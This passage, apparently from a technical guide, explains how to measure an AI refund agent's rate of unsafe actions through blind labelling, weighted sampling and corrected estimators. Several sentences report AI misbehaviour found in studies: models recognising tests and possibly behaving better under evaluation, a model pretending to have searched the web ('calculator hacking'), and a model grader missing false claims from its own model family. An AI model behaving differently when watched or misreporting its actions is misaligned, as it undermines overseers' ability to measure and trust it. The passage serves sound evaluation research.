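Gwet's AC1 is an alternative to kappa that estimates chance agreement differently. If q is the average share of cases that the two people call unsafe, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), which is small when unsafe cases are rare. Kappa's estimate is then close to 1, so a few disagreements reduce kappa a lot.

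A low kappa on rare cases can reflect unreliable labels rather than a quirk of the formula. The labellers in the table have not become worse, but their "unsafe" labels have become less reliable because there are now so many safe refunds to mislabel. At a prevalence of 4%, when one labeller marks a refund "unsafe", the other agrees only about half the time. AC1 rises as this happens, so reporting it alone would hide the problem.

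The best solution is to publish the counts behind these statistics. Yan reports an AC1 of 0.95 and a positive agreement of 91% alongside the kappa of 0.89. Together, these figures show that the high agreement did not come only from the common "no match" label.

When unsafe refunds are rare, one person's "unsafe" label is not enough for the shop's score. A second opinion on every "unsafe" label would remove many false ones, but the shop would also need second opinions on some "safe" labels to find unsafe refunds that the first person missed.

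### Language models as labellers

A language model is an inexpensive second labeller with no stake in the result. But if it helped write the rules or the first set of labels, it is no more independent than a rule author, because it may repeat its own mistakes. Another company's model may share some of those mistakes, as the experiments with AI-written programs showed.

In the sentence test by Li and colleagues, the grader was one of the four models whose agents had written the sentences. It missed four false assertions in the sample, three of them from agents running on the same model as the grader. The researchers conclude that this did not favour those agents. But missing an agent's false assertions makes the agent look more truthful, so the result, if anything, suggests that it did favour them, though three cases are too few to be sure.

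AuthorizationPairs used a language model more cautiously, having it label the 200 cases after three people had already done so. Of the model's 196 usable answers, 17 differed from the human labels, and 16 of those would have blocked a request that the people considered permitted. The researchers changed no labels in response. They were also testing the same model as a guardrail, so giving it a vote on the labels would have introduced incorporation bias.

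### A protocol

The order of the steps matters because each one closes off a way for the verdicts to influence the labels.

1. **Freeze the rules.** The shop saves the evaluator's code, runs it on the chosen refunds and locks the verdicts away. Publishing a checksum of the file lets others confirm later that nobody changed it.
2. **Write the harm standard.** Someone outside the rule team writes it, tries it on about 30 practice refunds that will not count, and then freezes it too.
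3. **Label blind and in duplicate.** Two people judge every refund separately, first for harm and then for compliance, with "undetermined" available for both.
4. **Publish the labels before adjudication.** Readers can then see how often the two people disagreed. A third person, who is not a rule author and can't see the verdicts, settles the differences.
5. **Unseal the verdicts.** The shop calculates the evaluator's score from the labels as they stand. It records any later correction in a separate column.

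Labelling 1,000 refunds twice, at three minutes each time, would take about 100 hours. If that is too much, the shop can double-label only a random sample, but more mistakes by individual labellers will remain in the rest.

Somebody will probably find a mistake in the frozen material. After labelling, Yan found three in the reference table of Claude Code's controls, including one entry that described a setting backwards. A check showed that none would have changed a label. The table stayed as it was during labelling, and the audit became part of the published record.

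### A blind comparison from 1979

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that used several hundred written rules to recommend antibiotics. Victor Yu, Lawrence Fagan and colleagues ran a blind evaluation of it on ten meningitis patients in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979). For each patient, they collected one prescription from MYCIN and nine from human prescribers, who included five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty.

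Eight outside experts then judged the prescriptions without knowing which ones came from the program. They considered 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five specialists.

The 65% would have looked poor without the comparison, which showed that the experts were about as critical of respected colleagues. Because the experts judged blind, their opinions about computers could not explain the result. The shop could do the same by mixing its evaluator's verdicts with those of experienced fraud staff and asking outsiders to judge them all blind.

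The experts could also accept a prescription that differed from the one they would have written, which answers much of O'Herlihy and Català's objection to scoring by agreement. The researchers checked whether each treatment covered the organism responsible, which is closer to a harm standard than an expert's approval is. MYCIN's treatments always covered the organism when it was treatable. But the study included only ten patients and compared prescriptions on paper, so it could not show whether patients would have recovered more often on MYCIN's advice.

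### AuthorizationPairs, step by step

AuthorizationPairs follows much of the protocol. Its 200 cases are 50 scenarios in four versions each, two permitted and two forbidden. Three people with security experience labelled every case independently. They saw the policy, the request and the evidence, but not any model's answers or each other's labels. Their guide gave one permitted and one forbidden example for each of 14 types of authorisation, and told them to mark a case "unclear" if the evidence supported more than one reading.

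All three labellers agreed on 186 of the 200 cases, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.91. Half the cases were forbidden, so kappa was not lowered by the rarity of forbidden cases, as it would be on ordinary traffic. The labellers settled the other 14 cases by discussion, which changed the majority's answer in three of them.

Since the final labels all match the benchmark's answer key, the majority must have matched it on 197 cases before the discussion, and all three changes were made to labels that had differed from the key. The difference is small, but 197 is the better measure of independent support. Readers can work it out only because *Same Operation, Different Permission* reports the number of changes.

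The labellers also saw all four versions of a scenario together. A labeller who noticed that two were always permitted could have worked out the fourth answer from the other three. Showing the versions separately and in random order would have prevented this.

Two cases remained open to interpretation. In one, a marketing approval was still active after someone had withdrawn a separate audit approval, but the text did not restate who had issued the marketing approval. The labellers considered the request permitted, while a stricter encoding of the policy left this undecided. The researchers kept both readings, and their conclusions did not change when they repeated the analysis without the two cases.

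The researchers drafted the scenarios with AI assistance, and they acknowledge that clinical, legal or financial specialists might interpret some of the policies differently from security experts. The labels also cover only whether an action was permitted. Labelling harm would require facts about what happened to the customer or patient afterwards, and the people in these scenarios are fictional.

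## How should a replay set be drawn so that it can estimate prevalence?

A replay set is a sample of recorded episodes that people label and the shop later runs its evaluator on. It can estimate prevalence if the shop draws it at random from a defined body of traffic and knows each episode's chance of selection. If the shop chooses 200 refunds some other way, two accountants can label them all perfectly and the labels still may not show how many unsafe refunds its agent makes.

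### Which refunds, when, and counted how

The shop first has to define which episodes the estimate covers. It might choose all episodes from 1 March to 31 May in which a customer asked version 5 of the agent for a refund. That includes runs that crashed halfway. It also includes requests the agent turned down, since withholding money the shop owes counts as harm too. The harm standard uses what is known 60 days after an episode, so the shop can't label the last episodes until 30 July. If the evaluator worked as a gate for part of the period, the shop should estimate prevalence for that part separately, because the gate changed what the agent did.

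The choice of unit matters just as much. Suppose 1,000 episodes contain 5,000 turns (replies by the agent) and 8,000 tool calls, and 20 of the episodes contain one unsafe call each. The rate is 2% of episodes, 0.4% of turns or 0.25% of calls. All three are correct, but anyone who compares one company's rate per call with another's rate per episode could be wrong by a factor of eight.

The unit also limits what labellers can notice. A labeller who judges single calls will see a split refund as two ordinary payments of 300 dollars. One who reads the whole episode will catch it, unless the customer got the payments in separate conversations. The shop would have to use the order as its unit to find refunds split across conversations.

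*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures violations of its content rules. Pinterest counts views, so a post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one. The share of users who saw at least one violating post is a separate measure, called "user reach". A shop that cares mainly about losses could similarly weight each refund by its amount.

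### Test sets with a built-in rate

A class-balanced set, such as the one in *AgentPolicyForge*, cannot be used to estimate prevalence because its developers chose the share of violations, as the rule authors did for their 200 cases. A balanced set could still give a fair estimate of sensitivity if its unsafe cases were a random sample of the unsafe episodes in real traffic, but someone would have to find those episodes before sampling them.

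Attack suites have the same problem in a less obvious form, because their failure rates look like measurements. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report results for OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which come from real conversations but made earlier models misbehave. For one model, GPT-5.4, the share of replies that broke the content rules was:

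| Category | Challenging Prompts | Ordinary ChatGPT traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.0137% |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.0634% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.0114% |

The failure rate on the prompts is about 1,200 times the rate in real use for violence and about 330 times for harassment. There were no failures on the prompts for non-violent wrongdoing. The direction of change on the prompts can also be wrong. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures involving violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns in real use.

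Williams and colleagues also fitted a separate conversion for each category, using three earlier models. The conversion for violence predicted 12.1 cases per 100,000 turns, close to the 13.7 observed, but the one for non-violent wrongdoing predicted only 0.7, against 11.4 observed. Fitting such a conversion also requires having already measured real traffic.

Models can also often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a language model to tell tests from real use, it classed at least 98.9% of runs from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, its failure rate in tests will be lower than in real use, even for identical requests.

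### Drawing refunds with known chances

In the simplest design, every episode has the same chance of selection, and the share of the sample labelled unsafe estimates prevalence directly. This design wastes labelling effort when the evaluator flags few episodes. If it flags 2,000 of 100,000 refund episodes, a random sample of 2,400 will contain only about 48 flagged ones, too few for a good estimate of precision.

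The shop can instead split the episodes by verdict and draw a random sample from each group, or stratum. Suppose it labels 400 of the 2,000 flagged episodes and 2,000 of the 98,000 unflagged ones. It then weights each labelled episode by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a flagged episode stands for 5 episodes and an unflagged one stands for 49.

| | Episodes | Labelled | Found unsafe | Weight | Estimated unsafe |
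|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 400 | 240 | 5 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 49 | 490 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,400 | 250 | | 1,690 |

In symbols, the estimate is

prevalence = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ),

where N is the number of episodes in the population, the sum runs over the labelled episodes, yᵢ is 1 if episode i is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is its chance of selection. An unsafe refund that the evaluator did not flag enters one sample in 49 and counts 49 times when it does. Averaged over all the samples the shop could have drawn, each unsafe refund therefore counts exactly once, and the estimate is unbiased.

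The shop's prevalence comes to 1,690/100,000, or 1.69%. The other measures follow from the same column:

- Precision is 240/400, or 60%.
- Sensitivity is 1,200/1,690, or about 71%.
- Specificity is 97,510/98,310, or about 99.2%, because an estimated 98,310 episodes are safe and the evaluator leaves all but 800 of them unflagged.

Without the weights, the shop would get a prevalence of 250/2,400, or 10.4%, and a sensitivity of 240/250, or 96%. Both would be far too high because the shop labeled so many flagged refunds.

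*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) used this design on a rule-based program that checks whether numbers in papers written by AI agents come from the experiments the papers describe. The program "certifies" a number when it finds a matching source. It certified about 23% of the numbers, but the researchers drew about 40% of their sample from that group to estimate precision better. In the raw sample, the program had certified 49% of the numbers that people could trace to the right source. After weighting, this fell to 35%. Annotators labelled the numbers without seeing the program's verdicts, but the labels were not fully independent, since the second annotator was a co-author.

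The person who draws the shop's sample has to know the verdicts, but the labellers must not. The shop should therefore shuffle the two groups together before handing them over, because labellers who received a batch of 400 in which most refunds looked bad could guess the verdicts. The shop also should not replace a hard case with an easier one, because the chances of selection would then be unknown.

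### Ten unsafe refunds among 2,000

The estimate of 490 missed refunds is based on only ten labels. An exact 95% interval for 10 out of 2,000 runs from about 0.24% to 0.92%, or 235 to 899 missed refunds across the 98,000 unflagged episodes. Sensitivity could therefore range from 84% (1,200/1,435) down to 57% (1,200/2,099).

This calculation treats the 1,200 as exact, which has little effect on the result because more than 90% of the variance in the estimated total comes from the unflagged group. For the same reason, labelling all 2,000 flagged refunds would hardly narrow the range for sensitivity. Halving the range would require labelling about 8,000 unflagged refunds instead of 2,000, which would add 300 hours of work at three minutes per refund.

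Stratifying by verdict also doesn't help much with finding misses. A plain random sample of 2,400 would have turned up about 12, slightly more than the ten here. The shop mainly gains a smaller margin of error on precision, which is under 5 percentage points with 400 flagged labels and would have been about 14 with the 48 expected in a random sample.

Suppose the labellers had found no unsafe refunds among the 2,000. Measured sensitivity would be 100%, but the shop could say with 95% confidence only that the rate of unsafe refunds among the unflagged ones was below 1 − 0.05^(1/2000), or about 0.15%. (Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer.) The evaluator could still have missed as many as 147 unsafe refunds, and its sensitivity could be as low as 89%.

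Label errors matter most in the unflagged group. If labellers wrongly called one safe refund in 200 unsafe, they would produce about ten false "unsafe" labels in a sample of 2,000 safe refunds, and those errors could account for the whole estimate of 490 misses. Second opinions on "unsafe" labels are therefore most valuable in this group.

### Labelling only the flagged refunds

Labeling unflagged refunds is tedious because the accountants read about 200 of them for each unsafe one they find. For flagged refunds, they read fewer than two.

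Without those labels, the shop would know that precision is about 60% and that the evaluator caught about 1,200 unsafe refunds, but it would know nothing about the other 98,000 episodes. Sensitivity could be anywhere from about 1%, if all of them were unsafe, to 100%, if none were, and labelling more flagged refunds would not narrow that range. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm the diagnosis mainly in patients who tested positive, so the people the test missed are never counted.

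In the 2026 study of numbers in AI-written papers, people could trace 19 of the 31 numbers that the program had not certified in the papers held back for the final test, or 57% after weighting. Someone who labelled only the certified numbers and assumed the rest were wrong would have put the program's sensitivity to traceable numbers at 100%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate it at 34% on those papers.

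Labelling unflagged refunds only when somebody complains is hardly better, because a fraudster who has received 450 dollars will not complain. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Refunds that drew complaints are still useful as a separate stratum, as long as refunds without complaints also have a known chance of selection.

### Looking harder where trouble is likely

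Outside information, such as complaints, can help the shop find more misses in the unflagged sample. Suppose that 8,000 of the 98,000 unflagged refunds look suspicious for a reason the rule ignores, such as several payments on one order, and that these contain 400 of the 490 misses. If the shop labels 1,000 of the suspicious refunds and 1,000 of the others, it can expect to find about 51 misses, compared with ten if it labels 2,000 drawn at random from all the unflagged refunds. The margin of error on the total number of misses shrinks by about a third.

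Pinterest does this continuously, with a risk score for every post in place of two groups. The sampling weight of post j is

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε),

where Cⱼ is its number of views and sⱼ is a score from the models that enforce the content rules. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and the score affect selection, and Pinterest uses 1 for both. The small constant ε keeps a post with a very low score in the running, and posts without a score get a typical one. The score never counts as a label. It only changes a post's chance of selection, and the estimate divides by that chance afterwards.

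Over a year of daily use, the share of violating posts in the sample was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times what selection by views alone would have given in three policy areas. Dobi and colleagues keep the prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can check the method but not the results.

They also simulated 300,000 posts, of which 0.5% broke the rules, to test how closely selection should follow the score. With 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. When selection follows the score that closely, violating posts with low scores rarely enter the sample, and those that do carry very large weights. Making the score less accurate had a milder effect. As the score became worse at separating violating posts from the rest, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed within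 0.3% of the truth on average.

A shop can still use this method with only a crude idea of what looks suspicious. A poor guess widens the intervals, but it doesn't bias the estimate as long as every refund has some chance of selection.

Pinterest labels the sample with a language model and regularly checks the model's labels against those of human reviewers. This makes 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day affordable, but a larger sample doesn't remove the model's mistakes. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of posts are violating and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable ones, about half the violations it reports are false. They therefore tune the model mainly to avoid false positives. They estimate its error rates on a random part of the same sample, because a convenient set of test posts could give different rates.

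### Refunds that come in groups

To save time, the shop might draw 200 customers and label ten refunds for each. If one of a fraudster's refunds is unsafe, the others probably are too, so these 2,000 labels estimate prevalence less precisely than labels for 2,000 refunds drawn independently. With a correlation of 0.3 between labels for the same customer, the formula for clustered test cases gives 2,000/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 540 independent labels.

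Drawing individual refunds at random avoids this loss. The interval for March to May is then correct even if a few customers caused most of the harm, but it applies only to those three months. If eight of the ten misses trace back to one fraud ring, the number next spring will depend largely on whether the ring is still active, and the interval does not include that uncertainty.

For claims about future customers, the shop can use a cluster bootstrap. A computer repeatedly draws customers from the sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result each time using all the labels of the customers drawn. The spread of these results gives the interval. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did this with whole papers, because numbers from one paper tend to be right or wrong together. On the eight held-out papers, the program's precision was 95%, with an interval from 85% to 100%. The interval is rough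 because there were so few papers.

### A sample that goes out of date

The estimate can start to go out of date as soon as the period ends. The shop may update the agent or change its returns policy, and fraudsters may discover the 500-dollar limit. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during one ChatGPT model's time in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions during use may explain some of that variation.

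Spreading the 2,400 labels over the 13 weeks would show whether precision was drifting, but not a weekly trend in misses, because the labellers would find fewer than one miss a week on average. Whether old labels can correct the flag count in a later period depends on which of the evaluator's error rates have stayed the same.

If the shop changes the evaluator, it can run the new version on the same 2,400 episodes with the same weights, because the labels describe the refunds, not the evaluator's verdicts, and the weights depend only on how the shop drew the sample. If the new version kept every correct flag and also caught six of the ten misses, estimated sensitivity would rise from 71% to (1,200 + 294)/1,690, or about 88%. This is a fair test only if the rule's authors have not studied those ten refunds. If they wrote the new rule to catch them, the shop needs a fresh sample.

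### Forecasting the next model's behaviour

Prevalence is harder to estimate for a new version of the agent, because the recorded episodes show what the old version did. To deal with this, OpenAI's researchers draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep each conversation up to that message and have the new model write the next reply. A language model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and once the model is released they measure the actual rate with the same grader.

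Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs from three of the releases. The forecast got the direction of change right for 12 of the 13 content categories whose actual rate changed by at least half, compared with 7 of 13 for the Challenging Prompts. They fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes.

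A much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model, predicted the rates no worse on average than the simulation did. The simulation was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories. It did better in the categories where the rate changed by at least half, and was closer in 8 of those 11. Forecasts are most useful when rates change, but nobody knows beforehand which categories will change that much.

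The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the researchers' term for the model using its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors remained when the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations, so the main cause was the difference between the simulated and real environments, not a change in what users asked.

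The forecasts also don't cover all ChatGPT use, because the sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Since the same grader scored the conversations behind both the forecast and the outcome, their agreement is little evidence that the grader is accurate. If it missed half the cases of some kind of misbehaviour both before and after release, the forecast could match the measured outcome perfectly while both were half the true rate.

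Researchers outside the company don't have these logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Across five models and 19 categories, 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is close enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one. But in the six categories most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. Public chats are mostly short and involve few tools, so they would be a poor substitute for the shop's own records.

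Rare events limit both studies. Sheahan and Carroll point out that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one case only if the true rate is about 0.003% or higher.

### What the log has to contain

None of this works if labellers can't tell from the record what happened. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, lists the evidence needed to reconstruct an agent's decision. Applied to refunds, much of his list comes down to:

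- the tool the agent called, with its arguments, the result or error, and the change to the shop's database
- the approval, including who gave it, on what authority and under which rule
- the version of the policy in force at the time
- the agent or person responsible for each step

The log has to save these facts as they stood when the agent acted. If it only links to the approvals database, a labeller in July may see an approval that a manager entered a week after the refund. The log should also include the order number, so that labellers can look up the delivery and any later card dispute.

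Running the agent again requires more information. Solozobov's conditions include the exact model version, everything the model had in front of it, its random settings and a way to recreate the effects of its tools. He checked four records with a program that tests only some of these conditions, and all four failed. The three that were not hand-made examples did not identify the exact model version. Four records are too few to show how common such gaps are, and Solozobov drew up the list of required evidence himself and has not yet tested it against other people's judgment. Still, a developer who plans to rerun old episodes should check for these fields before collecting a year of logs. Judging what a gate would have changed is harder still, because no log records what the agent would have done if the gate had refused an action.

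To estimate prevalence, the shop needs only enough information to label what actually happened, but even a few missing details can change the estimates a lot. Suppose the labellers could not decide about 20 of the 2,000 unflagged refunds because the approver's name was missing. If all 20 were unsafe, the estimate of missed refunds would rise from 490 to 1,470, and sensitivity would fall from 71% to 45%.

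## Can a small labelled sample correct the evaluator's count over a large log?

The shop's 2,400 labels cover refunds from March to May. In June, the evaluator flags 3% of refund episodes, up from 2%, and nobody has labelled a June episode yet. If the evaluator still makes mistakes at the same rates as in the spring, the shop can calculate June's prevalence from the flag rate without new labels. If those rates have changed, it has to label some June episodes, although using the evaluator's verdicts on the rest can reduce how many it needs.

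### From flags back to unsafe refunds

Some flags fall on unsafe refunds and the others are false alarms, so

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

The term 1 − specificity is the false-positive rate, the share of safe episodes that the evaluator flags. Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

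Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive it the same way for language models that grade other models' answers. The numerator is the flag rate minus the false-positive rate, which is the share of refunds the evaluator would flag if all of them were safe. The denominator, Youden's J, is the rate at which the evaluator flags unsafe refunds minus the rate at which it flags safe ones.

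Sensitivity estimated from the spring labels is 71.0%, and the false-positive rate is 0.81%. June's estimated prevalence is then (0.03 − 0.0081)/(0.710 − 0.0081), or about 3.1%. This is close to the raw flag rate of 3% only because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel. The estimate is uncertain because the spring sample contained only ten missed refunds. Using the 95% range for the spring misses alone, June's prevalence could be from 2.6% to 3.9%.

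The rule authors' 200 labels would not help here. Both sensitivity and specificity are 1 when estimated from them, so the formula becomes (flag rate + 1 − 1)/(1 + 1 − 1), which equals the flag rate. The shop would report the uncorrected 3.0% as a corrected figure.

### When the error rates change

Suppose the shop recalls a faulty toaster in June, and managers approve many large refunds by phone without recording the approval. These refunds are safe, but the rule flags them. If this raises the false-positive rate from 0.8% to 1.5%, the same flag rate of 3% implies a prevalence of (0.03 − 0.015)/(0.710 − 0.015), or about 2.2%. Someone who reused the spring error rates would report that the share of refunds that were unsafe had nearly doubled since the spring, from 1.7% to 3.1%, when it had risen by a little over a quarter.

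At such a low prevalence, the estimate depends much more on the false-positive rate than on sensitivity. Raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point lowers the June estimate by about 1.4 points, while raising sensitivity by one point lowers it by about 0.04. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a related method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. But sensitivity can change by much more than one point. If fraudsters learned about the 500-dollar limit and sensitivity fell to 40%, the June estimate would be 5.6%.

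Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that Rogan–Gladen stays valid when prevalence changes, as long as the judge's chances of flagging a safe case and an unsafe case stay the same. They consider this assumption reasonable for a model judge that keeps the same prompt. It is harder to defend for the refund rule, whose sensitivity is the share of unsafe refunds that are above 500 dollars and have no recorded approval. If unsafe refunds increase because customers have discovered split payments, sensitivity falls. An extra 1,000 split refunds per 100,000 episodes would raise prevalence from 1.7% to 2.7%, but the flag rate would stay at 2% and the corrected figure at 1.7%.

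The shop can check part of this in about ten hours by labelling 200 of June's flagged refunds. If the spring error rates still held, about 74% of the flags would be correct, compared with about 51% if the false-positive rate had risen to 1.5%. The margin of error with 200 labels is about 7 points, so the check would usually distinguish the two cases. It would not find the split refunds, because none of them were flagged.

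### One set of error rates for two agents

The shop may also want to know whether version 6 of its agent makes fewer unsafe refunds than version 5. Applying the evaluator's error rates on version 5 to both versions would save a lot of labelling. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this shortcut on exam answers from two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, graded by other models.

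On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models increased that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The correction made the error worse because the judge barely separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was about 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (0.38). With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which is too wide to show which model was more accurate.

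Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them as a warning sign. A small difference doesn't justify using the same error rates for both systems. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically level.

When failures are rare, two systems can have the same J and need very different corrections. If version 6 raised both the evaluator's sensitivity and its false-positive rate by 0.7 points, J would not change, but a flag rate of 3% would correspond to a prevalence of 2.1% instead of 3.1%. The shop should therefore compare the false-positive rates directly.

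### Adding fresh labels to the evaluator's count

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need sensitivity or specificity. It starts with the evaluator's average over the whole log and subtracts the average error that people find in a labelled sample:

prevalence = flag rate in the log − average of (verdict − label) in the sample,

where a flag and an "unsafe" label each count as 1. Suppose that the shop labels 1,000 of June's roughly 33,000 episodes, drawn at random:

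| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 963 | 969 |
| Total | 22 | 978 | 1,000 |

The evaluator flagged 31 episodes and 22 were unsafe, so it overcounted by 9 in 1,000, or 0.9 points. Subtracting that from the flag rate of 3.0% gives 2.1%.

The correction works however bad the evaluator is, provided that the labelled episodes are a random sample of the same traffic. But it doesn't transfer to a period with a different prevalence, even if the evaluator's error rates stay the same. In the spring, the evaluator overcounted by 0.31 points. Subtracting that from June's flag rate gives 2.7%, but the correct figure would be 3.1% if the spring error rates still held. Lee and colleagues simulated labelled and test cases with different true rates, and found that PPI was biased but Rogan–Gladen was not.

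A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the evaluator gets:

prevalence = share unsafe in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the log − flag rate in the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the evaluator. The value that minimises the variance in this example is about 0.5. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Labels used | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
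| Rogan–Gladen with spring error rates | none from June | 3.11% | depends on unchanged error rates |
| Rogan–Gladen with June error rates | 1,000 | 2.06% | ±1.2 points |
| Human labels alone | 1,000 | 2.20% | ±0.9 points |
| PPI | 1,000 | 2.10% | ±0.9 points |
| PPI++ | 1,000 | 2.15% | ±0.7 points |

(The margins are approximate because the sample contains only 22 unsafe refunds.)

Ordinary PPI is no more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. Its margin of error depends mainly on how often the evaluator is wrong, and the evaluator makes 21 mistakes per 1,000 refunds, which is close to the number of unsafe refunds. PPI++ is more precise. Without the evaluator, the shop would need about 1,500 human labels to get the same margin as PPI++.

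Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, no standard estimator using the same data beats PPI++ with the best λ. They also show that PPI++ with this λ is equivalent to finding the unsafe share separately among flagged and unflagged cases, then weighting each share by the size of its group. The shop estimated its spring prevalence this way, so PPI++ would not improve that estimate.

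### Results from model judges, and what applies to a rule

Most recent tests of these methods used language models as the judges. Chen and colleagues simulated 2,000 cases at a time, with human labels for 1% to 10% of them. The judges' sensitivity and specificity were between 60% and 80%. When both were 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers, to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot to another. For each of three pairs of chatbots, they had between 414 and 494 votes and treated 10% as labelled. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to tell us much. The uncorrected judge was worse, because for some pairs its narrow interval missed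 the true rate in every one of 1,000 random splits of the data.

The ranking of the methods applies to the refund rule, because Chen and colleagues prove it for any imperfect evaluator that is better than chance. The size of the gap between the methods does not carry over, because J was between 0.14 and 0.46 in their Arena data but is about 0.7 for the refund rule. The refund rule's Rogan–Gladen interval is less than twice as wide as its PPI++ interval. Chen and colleagues also did not simulate a prevalence below 10%.

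Human labels alone can give a more precise estimate than a corrected judge. Lee and colleagues compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with using the same number of human labels directly, and on Chatbot Arena the human labels were more precise for all seven judges tested. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to be more precise, even at the most favourable prevalence of 50%. In June, the refund rule's corrected estimate is less precise than human labels alone (±1.2 points against ±0.9), despite the rule's specificity of over 98%, because unsafe refunds are so rare.

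When labels are scarce, limiting the range of the estimated error rates may help. Shen and colleagues estimate prevalence and both error rates together, but restrict the error rates to ranges calculated from the labelled cases. On a set of safe and unsafe model outputs, this reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. Grouping cases by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group separately reduced the error by over 30% when there were few labels. A fixed rule has no confidence score, so the shop would have to group its refunds by something else, such as amount. Fixing the error rates at wrong values causes a bias that a larger log does not remove.

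A fixed rule gives the same result each time it runs on the same case, unlike a model judge, whose results can vary between runs. But Shen and colleagues also assume that a judge's decisions are independent from case to case. The refund rule breaks this assumption because it will miss the same trick every time one fraud ring uses it. Margins of error for future customers should therefore again come from a cluster bootstrap.

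### Evaluators with little or no signal

The Rogan–Gladen correction is unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to almost 1. The evaluator then flags safe and unsafe refunds at nearly the same rate, so a flag is little evidence that a refund is unsafe. High specificity alone does not prevent this. If a rule has a specificity of 97.5% but a sensitivity of only 5%, J is 0.025. A flag rate of 2.6% then gives a corrected prevalence of 4%, a rate of 3.5% gives 40%, and a rate of 2.4% gives a negative prevalence. Small errors in the estimated specificity have similarly large effects.

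PPI++ works better in this case. Fiedler points out that λ shrinks towards zero as J does, so the estimate comes to rely on the human labels alone, and the evaluator neither improves nor worsens it.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, using conversations generated by a test program. In one set of 100 conversations, the agent's automatic gate failed none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. When the flag rate is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is specificity − 1, which is zero or negative, so the formula cannot return a positive prevalence, whatever the true prevalence is.

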